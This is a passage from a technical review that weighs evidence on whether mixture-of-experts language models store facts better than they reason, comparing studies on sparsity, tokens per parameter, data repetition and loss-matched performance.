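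Fedus, Dean and Zoph stated in their review that sparse models would always look worse than dense ones per parameter. Jelassi and colleagues narrow this claim to reasoning tasks. Even the narrower claim may not hold if the sparse and dense models also get equal amounts of every other resource. Li, Lo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* that MoE models can outperform dense ones under that condition.

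In the results that Jelassi and colleagues describe, adding experts at equal active parameters kept raising world knowledge scores, while reasoning scores rose a little and then leveled off. Other results in the paper suggest that an MoE model should reason somewhat better than a dense one with the same active count, because the MoE models needed fewer active parameters to reach a given perplexity and did about as well as dense models on reasoning at equal perplexity. Some of this small advantage may not come from the idle experts. Each token passes through two experts, each as large as the dense model's single feed-forward layer, so the MoE models in the table have 13 to 26% more active parameters than the dense models of the same width.

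### How far the pretraining results can be trusted

Jelassi and colleagues published these scores as plots, for both the averages and the individual tests. On the poster, the axes run from 6 to 35% for world knowledge, from 39 to 53% for commonsense and from 2 to 44% for mathematics. The commonsense range is narrow partly because these tests are multiple-choice, with two to five options per question. Random guessing would average about 31% across the nine tests, so the weakest models were not far above chance. A leveling-off is easier to see in the mathematics scores because they span a wider range.

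The categories also overlap. ARC, SciQ and OpenbookQA count as commonsense reasoning here, although they are science quizzes that depend heavily on facts. HotpotQA and ComplexWebQuestions count as world knowledge, although they require a model to combine several facts. HellaSwag also counts as commonsense reasoning, unlike in the main analysis by Nakamura and colleagues. Because this mixing should shrink the gap between the category averages, the true difference between recall and reasoning may be larger. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks are neither pure memorization nor pure reasoning.

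The training text may have the opposite effect. The general corpus consisted of 37 billion tokens of educational web pages, 14 billion of synthetic textbook-style writing, 12 billion of Wikipedia and 1 billion from the training sets of the tests themselves. Wikipedia and the test training sets each appeared three times. Jelassi and colleagues included the training sets to make the models familiar with the tasks. But most questions in the world knowledge tests are about facts in Wikipedia, so the corpus repeated the material these tests draw on. Dense and MoE models were trained on the same text, which keeps the comparison fair, but a design good at storing text probably gains more from this corpus than from an ordinary one.

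They also used one learning rate and one batch size for every model, from width 256 to width 4,096. As in the loss studies, fixed settings could have hurt the performance of the MoE models or the widest dense ones, and the paper has no experiment that tests this. It also covers only one routing method, with k always set to 2.

Because every model trained on the same number of tokens, the larger ones had fewer tokens per parameter. The 2.1-billion-parameter dense model had about 30, compared with nearly 4,000 for the smallest dense model. Adding experts also lowers this ratio, so if reasoning needs more data per stored parameter than recall does, some of the leveling-off could come from too little training text instead of too little width.

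The most obvious limit is scale, because none of the pretrained models has more than about 2.1 billion parameters, and leading MoE models are hundreds of times larger. Small models solve few hard mathematics problems. Jelassi and colleagues expect the pattern to hold for larger models because it agrees with their theory, but they say this is not guaranteed.

### Seen and unseen mathematics problems

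The mathematical corpus provided another way to look for memorization. Of its 66 billion tokens, 55 billion came from Proof-Pile 2, a collection of scientific papers, mathematical web pages and code. Another 2 billion came from OpenMathInstruct, a set of 1.8 million worked solutions. The problems come from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, and Mixtral, an earlier MoE model, wrote the solutions (Jelassi and Malach, 2024).

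Jelassi and colleagues picked 1,319 GSM8K-style problems and 5,000 MATH-style problems that the models had seen in training, matching the sizes of the official test sets, which the models had not seen. They then subtracted each model's accuracy on the unseen problems from its accuracy on the seen ones. If the two sets were equally hard, a model that had learned only general methods would score about the same on both.

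On both GSM8K and MATH, MoE models with more than 159 million total parameters showed a larger difference than dense models with the same total. The difference could be large for either design, judging by the poster's axes, which go up to 30 percentage points for GSM8K and 45 for MATH. Jelassi and colleagues take the larger difference as a sign that MoE models are more prone to overfit the problems they train on, and suggest that this memorization may be harming reasoning.

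They point out that the models went through OpenMathInstruct only once, but in that single pass a model could still meet the same question over a hundred times, each time with a differently worded solution. The dataset has 1.8 million solutions to the roughly 15,000 problems in the GSM8K and MATH training sets, or around 120 per problem. The corpus also had three copies of MetaMathQA, which rewrites problems from the same two training sets. With this much repetition, it would be odd if a model with spare capacity had not learned some of the answers.

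The larger gap is weaker evidence for the second suggestion, that memorization harms reasoning. A gap can widen because a model does better on seen problems or because it does worse on unseen ones. At equal total parameters, the MoE models did worse on unseen mathematics, and they used much less computation per token. An MoE model could therefore solve only as many seen problems as its dense counterpart and still have a larger gap, without having memorized anything extra. A better test would compare MoE and dense models that solve the same share of unseen problems. If the MoE model solved more of the seen ones, the difference could not come from weaker reasoning and would likely come from memorization.

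## Can adding experts make reasoning worse while loss falls?

Adding experts can make a model worse at mathematics even while its pretraining loss keeps falling, as Nakamura and colleagues found in an ICLR 2026 oral paper. Jelassi and colleagues had seen reasoning scores only level off as they added experts. It is less clear that sparsity causes the drop, because the models with the most experts also had the least text per parameter and may have been short of data.

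### The experiment

The models follow Mixtral's design and have 16 layers each. Nakamura and colleagues varied the width (512, 1,024 or 2,048), the number of experts per layer (8, 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256) and k (2, 4, 8 or 16). Because k can't exceed the number of experts, and they lacked the computing resources for 256 experts at the largest width, there are 65 possible designs, with between 170 million and 7.1 billion active parameters. None is an ordinary dense transformer. A "denser" model in this study is an MoE model that uses a larger share of its experts, up to designs in which every expert processes every token.

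Of the 125 billion training tokens, 43 billion came from web pages, 32 billion from mathematics, 49 billion from scientific papers, books and reference works, and 1 billion from code. Every model had the same peak learning rate.

Nakamura and colleagues recorded each model's pretraining loss, and its task loss and accuracy on four tests. They used TriviaQA and HellaSwag to represent memorization, and GSM8K and GSM-Plus to represent reasoning. GSM-Plus contains eight altered versions of each GSM8K problem. It therefore tests whether a model can handle changes in a problem, but it is not an independent sample of mathematics.

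### Where the mathematics scores turn down

Pretraining loss fell steadily as the number of experts grew with width and k fixed. Active parameters and training compute stayed almost constant. On TriviaQA and HellaSwag, task loss also fell and accuracy rose. On GSM8K and GSM-Plus, task loss fell at first, then rose while pretraining loss was still falling. GSM8K accuracy rose and then fell. Models with more active parameters reached a lower minimum task loss, and their task loss began to rise at a lower pretraining loss.

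Loss on held-out text from the same corpus also kept falling. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the larger models had memorized their training text and become worse at predicting new text in general.

One group of five models shows how large the drop can be. All five have a width of 2,048 and a k of 2, so each has about 1.5 billion active parameters and took about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs to train. The last column comes from a chart by Nakamura and colleagues showing which of the 1,319 GSM8K problems each model solved. The parameter counts are calculated from the models' published dimensions.

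| Experts per layer | Total parameters | Tokens per parameter | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.9 billion | 32 | 339 (25.7%) |
| 16 | 7.1 billion | 18 | 373 (28.3%) |
| 32 | 13.6 billion | 9 | 325 (24.6%) |
| 64 | 26.4 billion | 5 | 317 (24.0%) |
| 128 | 52.2 billion | 2 | 266 (20.2%) |

The model with 128 experts solved 107 fewer problems than the one with 16. The standard error of that difference from sampling test problems is about 22, so the choice of problems is very unlikely to explain the drop. The exact position of the peak is less certain, because the first two models differ by only 34 problems. Variation between training runs would add to the uncertainty.

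The five models also often solved different problems. Only 60 problems were solved by all five, while 701 were solved by at least one, nearly twice as many as the best model solved alone. Either the number of experts affects which problems a model is good at, or success on any one problem is largely luck for models this weak.

Every doubling of the experts in this table adds effective compute as measured by pretraining loss. But the gains stop at 16 experts when measured by GSM8K, and the model with 128 experts does worse on that benchmark than the model with 8.

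### How well the decline holds up

The corpus included GSM8K's training set and several collections of synthetic problems in the same style, so memorization could again be distorting the results. To test this, Nakamura and colleagues replaced the training set and the main collections related to it, about 6 billion tokens, with other mathematical text. GSM8K scores dropped overall, but they still peaked and then fell as the number of experts increased. A small portion of MetaMath, which contains rewritten problems, stayed in the corpus, but direct memorization of GSM8K-style text is unlikely to be the main cause of the rise and fall.

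Depth made little difference either. When Nakamura and colleagues plotted accuracy against tokens per parameter, models with 32 layers followed the same pattern as models with 16. Reinforcement learning and repeated sampling after pretraining raised scores but did not remove the decline in accuracy.

The learning-rate experiment is harder to interpret. Nakamura and colleagues trained models with 16 experts, two of them active per token, at learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.0064. Among models with the same training loss, those with lower learning rates or smaller initial weights did better at mathematics. TriviaQA and HellaSwag scores barely depended on either setting. So models with the same loss can differ in reasoning even when their sparsity is the same.

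Nakamura and colleagues report that the effect of sparsity persists when they control for the learning rate. This experiment can't establish that, because the number of experts never varied in it. Using a fixed learning rate and batch size may also distort the results here. Li and colleagues warn that even a change in the number of experts can shift the best values of both, and they chose them separately for each of their models.

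Loss and test scores have also diverged in models that work with images. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) describes vision-language models with "null experts", which do no computation, so some tokens get less processing than others. At constant average compute, training loss fell steadily as the share of null experts rose. The average score on ten benchmarks, most of them about understanding images, peaked when about half the expert slots were null and then dropped. The comparison is loose because these benchmarks don't isolate reasoning and the sparsity is of a different kind, but the result does suggest that the divergence isn't limited to arithmetic problems.

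### Sparsity or total size?

Nakamura and colleagues also compared models with equal active parameters and plotted their scores against the share of experts in use. On TriviaQA and HellaSwag, sparser models did better at every active parameter count. On the mathematics tests, sparser models did better at small active parameter counts, but denser models overtook them as the count grew. Nakamura and colleagues take this to mean that the best sparsity for reasoning depends on the compute budget, and denser models may be preferable when compute is plentiful.

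Nakamura and colleagues describe the same results more simply by plotting accuracy against tokens per total parameter. Scores on the two memorization tests kept rising as this ratio fell, but mathematics scores peaked at around 20 tokens per parameter. In a talk also titled *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, co-author Yokota (2025) made the stronger claim that mathematical reasoning has a best ratio whatever the size of the model.

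If so, the shift towards denser models is largely a matter of arithmetic. With 125 billion tokens, 20 tokens per parameter means about 6 billion total parameters. A narrow model needs a great many experts to get that large, and a wide one needs few:

| Width | Experts that come closest to 20 tokens per parameter | Total parameters | Sparsity at k = 2 | Tokens per parameter with the most experts tested |
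|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 256 | 6.6 billion | 99.2% | 19 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 6.7 billion | 96.9% | 5 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 7.1 billion | 87.5% | 2 |

The narrowest models never went far below 20 tokens per parameter, so we would expect extra experts to keep helping them. The widest models fell below that ratio after the first doubling. Raising k also lowers the best sparsity. If 16 experts is the best number at a width of 2,048, then the best sparsity is 87.5% when k is 2 and zero when k is 16, at the same total size. A fixed best size would therefore make denser models perform better when more experts are active, even if sparsity itself did no harm.

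Active parameters still matter. At the same number of tokens per parameter, models with a larger k did better at mathematics, which is unsurprising because they use more computation on each token and so more training compute. Nakamura and colleagues found that k made a negligible difference when they held active parameters constant.

The figure of 20 is approximate. The neighboring designs have ratios of about 9 and 32 to 36, so the true peak could be anywhere in between. The figure also happens to match the Chinchilla study's rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, but that rule is meant to minimize loss in dense models for a given compute budget.

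A more basic limitation of the main sweep is that it used a fixed number of tokens, so it can't distinguish a best ratio of 20 tokens per parameter from a best size of about 6 billion parameters. Telling them apart would require varying the number of experts at two or more training lengths.

### Were the models short of data?

If the ratio is what matters, more training text should move the peak towards more experts. Nakamura and colleagues write that larger corpora could favor sparser models "even for reasoning skills", and in their conclusion they recommend denser layers when data is limited and sparser ones when it is abundant. In the first version of the paper, they called their conclusions "suggestive rather than prescriptive" and asked for tests at the scale of trillions of tokens.

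The shortage must be in the text each expert processed, since every model read all 125 billion tokens. With k at 2, an average expert processed about 31 billion tokens in a layer with 8 experts, but only about 2 billion in a layer with 128.

A dense model that is too large for its data is usually a poor use of compute, but it still tends to have a lower loss than a smaller model trained on the same text. So having too little data per parameter would more easily explain why extra experts stop helping than why they make reasoning worse. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that memorization benefits from the extra storage even when each expert has been trained on little text, while reasoning suffers because it needs more training per parameter. This explanation fits their results, but they did not test it separately.

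They did train one model for longer, raising its training text from 125 billion to 1 trillion tokens. That model has a width of 2,048, 16 experts and a k of 2.

| Test | 125 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 27.9% | 53.5% |
| HellaSwag | 42.6% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 31.8% | 36.3% |
| GSM-Plus | 18.8% | 21.4% |

(The GSM8K score of 31.8% is higher than the 28.3% implied by the chart of solved problems, so the two analyses probably prompted or scored the model differently.)

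With eight times the text, the TriviaQA score nearly doubled, while GSM8K rose by only 4.5 points. This doesn't show that reasoning can't benefit from more data, because the longer run mostly added web pages. Judging by the sizes of the sources, mathematics made up about 26% of the smaller corpus and less than 7% of the larger one, so the model saw only about twice as much mathematics. Nakamura and colleagues also attribute the small gain to a lack of good mathematical text.

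The run also tested only one number of experts. That model was already close to the supposed best ratio of tokens to parameters at 125 billion tokens, so it was the design least likely to show a shortage of data. Training the 128-expert model on 1 trillion tokens, or about 19 tokens per parameter, would have been more informative. If it then beat the 16-expert model at mathematics, the decline would come from too little data. If it still lost and the corpus contained enough mathematics, sparsity would be the better explanation.

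Evidence from dense models supports part of the data explanation. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) asked whether the best balance between parameters and training text differs between skills. They trained dense models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. At each budget, larger models were trained on fewer tokens. They looked for the model size with the lowest task loss on each of 19 datasets.

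Relative to the model size that an existing scaling law recommends for general text, factual question answering favored larger models trained on less text, and code favored smaller models trained on more. So facts and code respond differently to the ratio of tokens to parameters even when there are no idle experts.

The training mix had nearly three times as much factual text as code, which could have produced the difference. So Roberts and colleagues varied the share of code from about 11% to more than 80%, and the share of factual text from 22% to 85%, at the smallest budget. The best model size for a skill grew with its share of the text, but at equal shares it was still larger for factual questions than for code. The researchers suspect this is because facts are harder to compress.

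The effect of the mix is encouraging for sparse models. If mathematics behaves like code, adding mathematical text would raise the number of parameters a model can use well, and the peak that Nakamura and colleagues found would move towards more experts. But Roberts and colleagues did not test mathematics. They used code as a stand-in to avoid having to define reasoning, and they caution that other kinds of reasoning may behave differently. Dense models also can't show whether the ratio that matters is tokens per total parameter or per active parameter, because the two are the same in a dense model.

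Their results also show that the model size that looks best depends on the text used to measure loss. Changing the text could shift that size by more than 30% at the smallest budget and by more than 10% at the three largest. A loss-matched multiplier therefore depends partly on how much code or factual material the test text contains.

### Code and repeated text

Nakamura and colleagues repeated their sweep for programming. They trained new models on 95 billion tokens of educational Python code and 30 billion tokens of web text, and tested them on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. As with mathematics, sparser models did better when the active parameter count was small, and denser models did better when it was large. Past a certain number of experts, the models solved fewer problems even though their pretraining loss was lower. Stricter versions of the two tests,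 HumanEval+ and MBPP+, gave the same result.

This is weaker evidence than the mathematics results. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a score of 25% has a standard error of more than 3 points, and the models' scores span only about 15 points. The Python text was also only about 24 billion tokens long, and the models trained on it for four epochs.

Repeating training data seems to hurt sparse models more than dense ones. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared dense and MoE models with equal active parameters (80 million, 200 million or 1 billion) and equal training compute. In the main experiments, each model trained on about 20 tokens per active parameter. The unique share of this text ranged from all of it down to a small sample that the model saw hundreds of times.

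Dense models began to get slightly worse at eight repetitions, and MoE models at four. Up to 16 repetitions, the MoE models were still ahead. At 32, the order reversed. For the smallest size, Jha and colleagues report these average losses on held-out text:

| Model with 80 million active parameters | Text seen once | Text seen 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4.81 | 5.48 |
| MoE, 64 experts, 4 active | 4.46 | 6.32 |

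The damage depended on total parameters. Repetition hurt a dense model with about 200 million parameters about as much as it hurt MoE models of similar total size, which had only 80 million active parameters. Training for four times as long with the same number of repetitions hardly changed the pattern.

Part of the reason may be that routing becomes fixed early. In the second half of training, more than 90% of test tokens kept the same top expert from one checkpoint to the next, so each expert probably trained repeatedly on much the same small share of the text. Dropout, a standard method that switches off random parts of a network during training, greatly reduced the damage. With enough dropout, MoE models beat dense ones even at 64 repetitions. But dropout did not make the routing less fixed, so Jha and colleagues conclude that the main problem lies in what the experts learn.

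Jha and colleagues first saw repeated data harm MoE models at four repetitions, which is also how often Nakamura and colleagues repeated the Python text for their coding models. Including web text may not have prevented this harm, because when Jha and colleagues combined repeated code with unique web pages, loss on code rose in the same way whatever the proportions. Repetition could therefore account for some of the decline in coding scores, but probably not all of it, because the MoE models Jha and colleagues tested were still well ahead of dense ones at four repetitions. Repetition can't explain much of the decline in mathematics, where Nakamura and colleagues drew their 125 billion tokens from a pool nearly eight times as large.

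Jha and colleagues measured accuracy on general tests such as HellaSwag, but did not test reasoning. Accuracy was close to chance in most cases, so their evidence is almost entirely about loss. With heavy repetition, their models' loss on new text got worse, whereas in the mathematics experiments it kept improving as reasoning got worse.

Li and colleagues found repetition much less harmful. They compared MoE and dense models at equal total parameters and equal training compute, with at least 20 training tokens per total parameter. The MoE models needed more tokens to use the same compute. To keep the amount of unique text equal, they had MoE models of about 7 billion total parameters reuse the dense model's 68 billion tokens, up to about nine times for the sparsest. The repetition made the models only slightly worse at predicting text.

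Their models had nearly 10 unique tokens per total parameter. The largest MoE model in the repetition study had 8.5 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, so at eight repetitions it had about 0.3 unique tokens per parameter. That difference may explain why the results disagree, although training longer at the same number of repetitions had little effect, which weakens this explanation. Nakamura and colleagues' largest coding model had about 52 billion total parameters and roughly one unique token per parameter, much closer to the conditions in which Jha and colleagues saw serious damage.

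## At equal loss, do sparse and dense models reason equally well?

Sparse and dense models with the same pretraining loss get similar scores on most multiple-choice tests, but researchers disagree about mathematics. Jelassi and colleagues found that MoE models recalled more facts than dense models with the same loss and were about equally good at reasoning. Abnar and colleagues found that scores on most tests depended on loss alone, but denser models were slightly better at answering questions about a passage. Nakamura and colleagues found that, among models with the same loss, those using more computation per token did better at mathematics.

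The answer determines whether a loss-matched compute multiplier also holds for reasoning.

### Three comparisons

Jelassi and colleagues reused their pretrained models and plotted test accuracy against perplexity on 5,000 held-out sequences from the same mix of text as the training data. At the same perplexity, the MoE models consistently beat the dense ones on world knowledge. The two did about equally well on commonsense and mathematics. However, an MoE model sometimes needed far more total parameters to reach the same perplexity as a dense model.

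They explain this by noting that a model can lower its loss in different ways, such as memorizing text or getting better at reasoning. They think the architecture influences the mix, and that MoE models lean towards memorization. However, loss is an average, so if one of two models with the same loss predicts facts better, it must predict something else worse. If the MoE models were worse at reasoning, they should have scored lower than the dense models on the reasoning tests, and they did not. They may have been worse at predicting text that none of the tests covers.

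Abnar and colleagues gave their models a few worked examples of each task in the prompt and plotted the error rate against pretraining loss at each level of sparsity. On language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, models with the same loss had about the same error rate, however sparse they were. The exception was reading comprehension, where sparser models did worse on tests such as SQuAD and CoQA, which ask questions about an accompanying passage. The researchers suggest that sparser models may do too little computation when they answer, but say that this needs further analysis.

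They describe this exception differently in the introduction and the appendix. In the introduction, they write that sparser models do worse on tasks that "presumably require more 'reasoning'", but the evidence is reading comprehension. In the appendix, which covers more tests, they call the denser models' advantage "slight" and write that sparsity does not change the relationship between loss and test performance. Finding an answer in a passage takes careful reading but usually few steps of inference, and none of the tests in this comparison is mathematical. The result is better evidence about using information in the prompt than about reasoning in general.

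It does fit the earlier result for Switch-C, which scored lower on SQuAD than Switch-XXL despite a similar pretraining loss.

The sweep by Nakamura and colleagues has no ordinary dense models, so they compared sparser MoE models with denser ones. They plotted error rates against training loss and included checkpoints saved partway through training. On TriviaQA and HellaSwag, the error rate followed the loss and hardly depended on sparsity. Sparsity had a strong effect on mathematics, where, at the same training loss, models with more active compute were more accurate and those with a larger k consistently beat those with a smaller one.

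This comparison cannot show that active compute causes the difference in mathematical performance. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so a model with fewer active parameters generally needs more total parameters to reach the same final loss. It therefore has less training text per parameter, which could explain its weaker mathematics equally well. The partly trained checkpoints allow other pairings at equal loss, but they differ in how much text the models had trained on and how far the learning rate had fallen.

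### The same tests under different labels

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from how each group categorized its tests. The first two studies share many tests but put them in different categories, and HellaSwag has a different label in each of the three studies.

| Test | Jelassi and colleagues | Abnar and colleagues | Nakamura and colleagues | Result at equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Commonsense reasoning | Language understanding | Memorization | Similar scores in all three |
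| WinoGrande | Commonsense reasoning | Language understanding | Not included | Similar scores in both |
| ARC Easy and Challenge | Commonsense reasoning | World knowledge | Not included | Similar scores in both |
| TriviaQA | World knowledge | Not included | Memorization | MoE models ahead in the first study, little effect of sparsity in the third |
| SQuAD and CoQA | Not included | Reading comprehension | Not included | Denser models slightly ahead |
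| GSM8K | Mathematics | Not included | Reasoning | Similar scores in the first study, more active compute better in the third |

(The results for Jelassi and colleagues are averages over each category.)

Abnar and colleagues used seven of the nine commonsense tests that Jelassi and colleagues used, but spread them over three categories. So when Jelassi and colleagues report a tie on reasoning, and Abnar and colleagues report that world knowledge follows loss, they are partly describing the same result on the same tests.

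The labels also explain an apparent conflict over factual knowledge. Abnar and colleagues found no advantage for sparse models on world knowledge, but they measured it with the two ARC sets and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. None of these mainly tests recall of specific facts, as TriviaQA does, so their result is weak evidence on whether experts help recall at equal loss.

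After relabeling, two direct conflicts remain, on TriviaQA and GSM8K, both between Jelassi and colleagues and Nakamura and colleagues.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that experts improve loss more than reasoning is stronger than the claim that they improve recall more than reasoning. If recall improves faster than loss while reasoning keeps pace with loss, only the second claim is true.

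Suppose a sparse model matches the loss of a denser model trained with four times as much compute, so its loss-matched multiplier is 4. The two studies that tested both recall and mathematics imply different multipliers on those tasks:

| Study | Recall multiplier | Mathematics multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues | Above 4 | About 4 |
| Nakamura and colleagues | About 4 | Below 4 |

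In both rows, the extra experts help recall more than mathematics, but the studies differ on which skill loss tracks. The loss-matched figure is right for mathematics and too low for recall in the first row, and right for recall and too high for mathematics in the second. On most of the tests Abnar and colleagues used, the multiplier would be about 4 throughout, though slightly lower for reading comprehension.

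Most of the evidence in the previous sections, including the phone-book experiment and the comparisons at equal total parameters, supports only the weaker claim that stored parameters help recall more than reasoning. The stronger claim, that reasoning falls behind loss, rests mostly on mathematics and code experiments from one group, Nakamura and colleagues, who found that GSM8K scores fell while loss kept improving. Switch-XXL's SuperGLUE score also suggests this, but that comparison was uneven.

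### Why the mathematics results might differ

The most likely explanation, though untested, is that the two groups measured loss on different text. For the mathematics comparison, Jelassi and colleagues trained models on mathematical text and measured perplexity on held-out text of the same kind. Two models with equal perplexity were therefore about equally good at predicting mathematics, so their similar scores on mathematical tests are not surprising.

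Nakamura and colleagues measured loss on a mixed corpus that was only about a quarter mathematics. On such a corpus, a sparse model can have the same average loss as a denser one while predicting mathematics less well. For example, its loss could be 0.06 higher on the mathematics and 0.02 lower on the rest. Both studies could then be right, and loss on mathematical text would be a better guide to mathematical skill than loss on general text.

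The same argument doesn't explain the TriviaQA results. Wikipedia made up about 19% of the general corpus in Jelassi et al. and about 3% of the one in Nakamura et al. Models with equal loss should therefore have had more similar factual knowledge in the first study, but that is where the MoE models had an advantage. One possible reason is that the first corpus contained repeated Wikipedia text and test questions, which probably favored models that could store more. Another is that only the first study included ordinary dense models.

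The models in the two studies also had different amounts of training text per parameter. Jelassi and colleagues' largest dense model had about 30 tokens per parameter. A rough count from the published dimensions suggests that their widest MoE model with 64 experts was larger, with about 3 to 4 billion parameters and 16 to 23 tokens per parameter. By this estimate, their models barely went below the ratio at which mathematics scores peaked for Nakamura and colleagues, whose largest models were far below it. If too little text per parameter harms reasoning, Jelassi and colleagues would have seen little of that harm.

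Abnar and colleagues may have gone further in that direction. Li and colleagues argue that Abnar's models were probably undertrained, citing sizes of up to 30 billion total parameters and a budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs. At 98% sparsity, a model of that size could train on less than one token per total parameter. (The study's largest budget was ten times higher, so the criticism doesn't apply equally to every model.) The slight weakness in reading comprehension could therefore come from too little training text rather than too little computation per token. Abnar and colleagues didn't test mathematics at equal loss, so their results can't show whether it suffered more.

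Differences in sparsity explain less, because all three studies included very sparse models. Jelassi and colleagues trained MoE models with between 75 and 99% of their experts unused, and the models in the other two studies ranged from no unused experts to 98 or 99%. The very sparse models did, however, differ greatly in size and training.

Prompt format also matters, but it probably did not create denser models' advantage. Nakamura and colleagues tested GSM8K with four worked examples in the prompt. When they varied the number of examples, scores were unstable and dropped sharply for models with few experts. For a given k, those are the denser models, so the examples may have hidden part of their advantage. The researchers omitted the examples when they tested repeated sampling, and the mathematics scores still declined as models grew.

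Scores near chance can also make models look equal when they are not. On a four-option test, two models that guess will both score about 25%, even if one predicts text much better. Jha and colleagues found that accuracy stayed near chance on every general test they used except HellaSwag, even for models with 1 billion active parameters. Training such a model in their main setup takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, which is within the range of budgets Abnar and colleagues used. Some of the ties in Abnar and colleagues' study may therefore involve models that had learned little of the task.

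Task loss registers small improvements in the probability of the right answer, even when accuracy is near chance. Jha and colleagues found that it loosely followed loss on held-out text, with a good deal of noise. Nakamura and colleagues found a decline in mathematics that also appeared in task loss, so near-chance accuracy can't explain it.

### Does loss determine skill in other models?

Even before these comparisons, researchers had reason to doubt that equal loss means equal skill. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed that models with the same architecture and loss can still differ in ability. They generated artificial text from known sources, including a random grammar and a language model with a restricted vocabulary, so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models close to it.

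Models with almost the same loss performed differently on downstream tasks. Performance kept improving when training continued after the loss had leveled off, and larger models beat smaller ones. Models trained with an extra objective designed to hurt downstream performance did worse than models trained normally.

Liu and colleagues also considered an extreme case, a lookup table that gives exactly the right probability for every missing word and so has the lowest possible loss. But a simple classifier given those probabilities as input did worse than one given a trained language model's internal representations. A model can therefore predict text perfectly without organizing the information in a way that helps with other tasks.

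The researchers link the differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss changes when the parameters change slightly. Among models with the same loss, flatter ones did better on later tasks. The researchers also proved that a standard training method favors flat solutions for models near the minimum loss.

These experiments are limited evidence about how MoE and dense models compare. The models had at most 730 million parameters, and most filled in missing words instead of predicting the next one. The effects were clearest near the minimum possible loss, which Liu and colleagues say currently takes too much computation to reach on real text. The larger models also had more stored parameters and used more computation per token. A sparse model that matches a dense one in loss usually has more stored parameters but uses less computation per token, so we can't tell from these results which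 would reason better.

*GLM-4.5* (2025), a technical report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, gives a more recent example. It describes an MoE model with 355 billion total and 32 billion active parameters. Each attention layer has 96 heads (units that attend to the text in parallel), about 2.5 times the usual number for the model's width. The extra heads did not lower training loss, but they consistently raised scores on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks).

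GLM-4.5's developers also used more layers and fewer experts than other large MoE models because they had found that deeper models reasoned better. GLM-4.5 has 160 experts in each MoE layer, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3 and 384 in Kimi K2. The developers don't report scores for either comparison or say whether the deeper and shallower models had the same loss.

If the heads stay the same size, adding more of them increases computation per token, so this result fits the view that active compute helps reasoning at equal loss. But the change was to attention, not to the experts, so the result is only indirect evidence about sparsity. Calling MMLU a reasoning benchmark is also questionable, because it requires a lot of factual knowledge. Elsewhere, *GLM-4.5* groups it with SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, as a "general" benchmark.

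The best evidence that loss does determine skill comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, who used more than 6,000 checkpoints to study what affects the relationship between pretraining loss and task loss. In their experiments, it generally followed a curve of this form:

task loss ≈ K · (pretraining loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on the pretraining text and the task, respectively, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which processes text without attention, hardly moved it, and neither did changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings. The researchers conclude that developers can choose an architecture for its training efficiency without harming performance on later tasks. If this also held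 for MoE models, it would justify using loss-matched effective compute.

They also compared pairs of Llama and Mamba models that had each trained on about 8 billion tokens. The larger pairs have about 420 million parameters per model:

| Training text | Model | Loss on that kind of text | HellaSwag task loss | ARC Easy task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 5.27 |
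| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 5.73 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.23 | 6.07 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 3.26 | 5.96 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 2.94 | 6.34 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 2.95 | 6.25 |

Models with the same pretraining loss performed almost identically on HellaSwag but varied more on ARC Easy. After training on FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's task loss on ARC Easy was 0.46 lower than Llama's. A smaller Mamba model, with 368 million parameters and a higher pretraining loss of 2.98, also beat the larger Llama model on that test, with a task loss of 5.42. But Llama was slightly ahead after training on the other two corpora, so neither architecture had a consistent advantage. Models with equal loss seem to perform similarly across a set of tests, but their differences on a single test could noticeably change a task-matched multiplier.

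Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test MoE models, so they go too far in arguing from the consistency of their results that other architectures are unlikely to behave very differently. They tested Llama and Mamba, which process text differently but, unlike MoE models, both use essentially all their parameters on every token. Their nine tests are all multiple-choice and include HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC, where the MoE studies consistently found loss to be a good guide to performance. None is like GSM8K, which requires a model to work out an answer.

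Different tests may also explain a disagreement about learning rates. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the learning rate had a negligible effect on the relationship between losses, whereas Nakamura and colleagues found that it changed mathematics scores at equal loss. But Nakamura and colleagues saw almost no effect on HellaSwag, the only test both groups used.

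## Why might experts store facts better than they reason?

The most likely explanation is that a model can recall a fact if it has stored it and can find it, whereas reasoning takes computation on every token. Extra experts add storage, and the router needs little computation to find the right one. But extra experts add no width or depth, and almost no computation per token. The evidence that experts store facts efficiently is strong. It is less clear which missing resource limits reasoning, and one recent design improved reasoning scores by replacing some of its experts with a lookup table.

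### A minimum width that experts can't replace

Jelassi and colleagues support their experiments with a proof about a simple problem on a network of points. In the "length-2 path" problem, a model must decide whether any third point connects directly to both a given source and a given destination. Harder tasks, such as finding shortest paths, include this problem as a special case.

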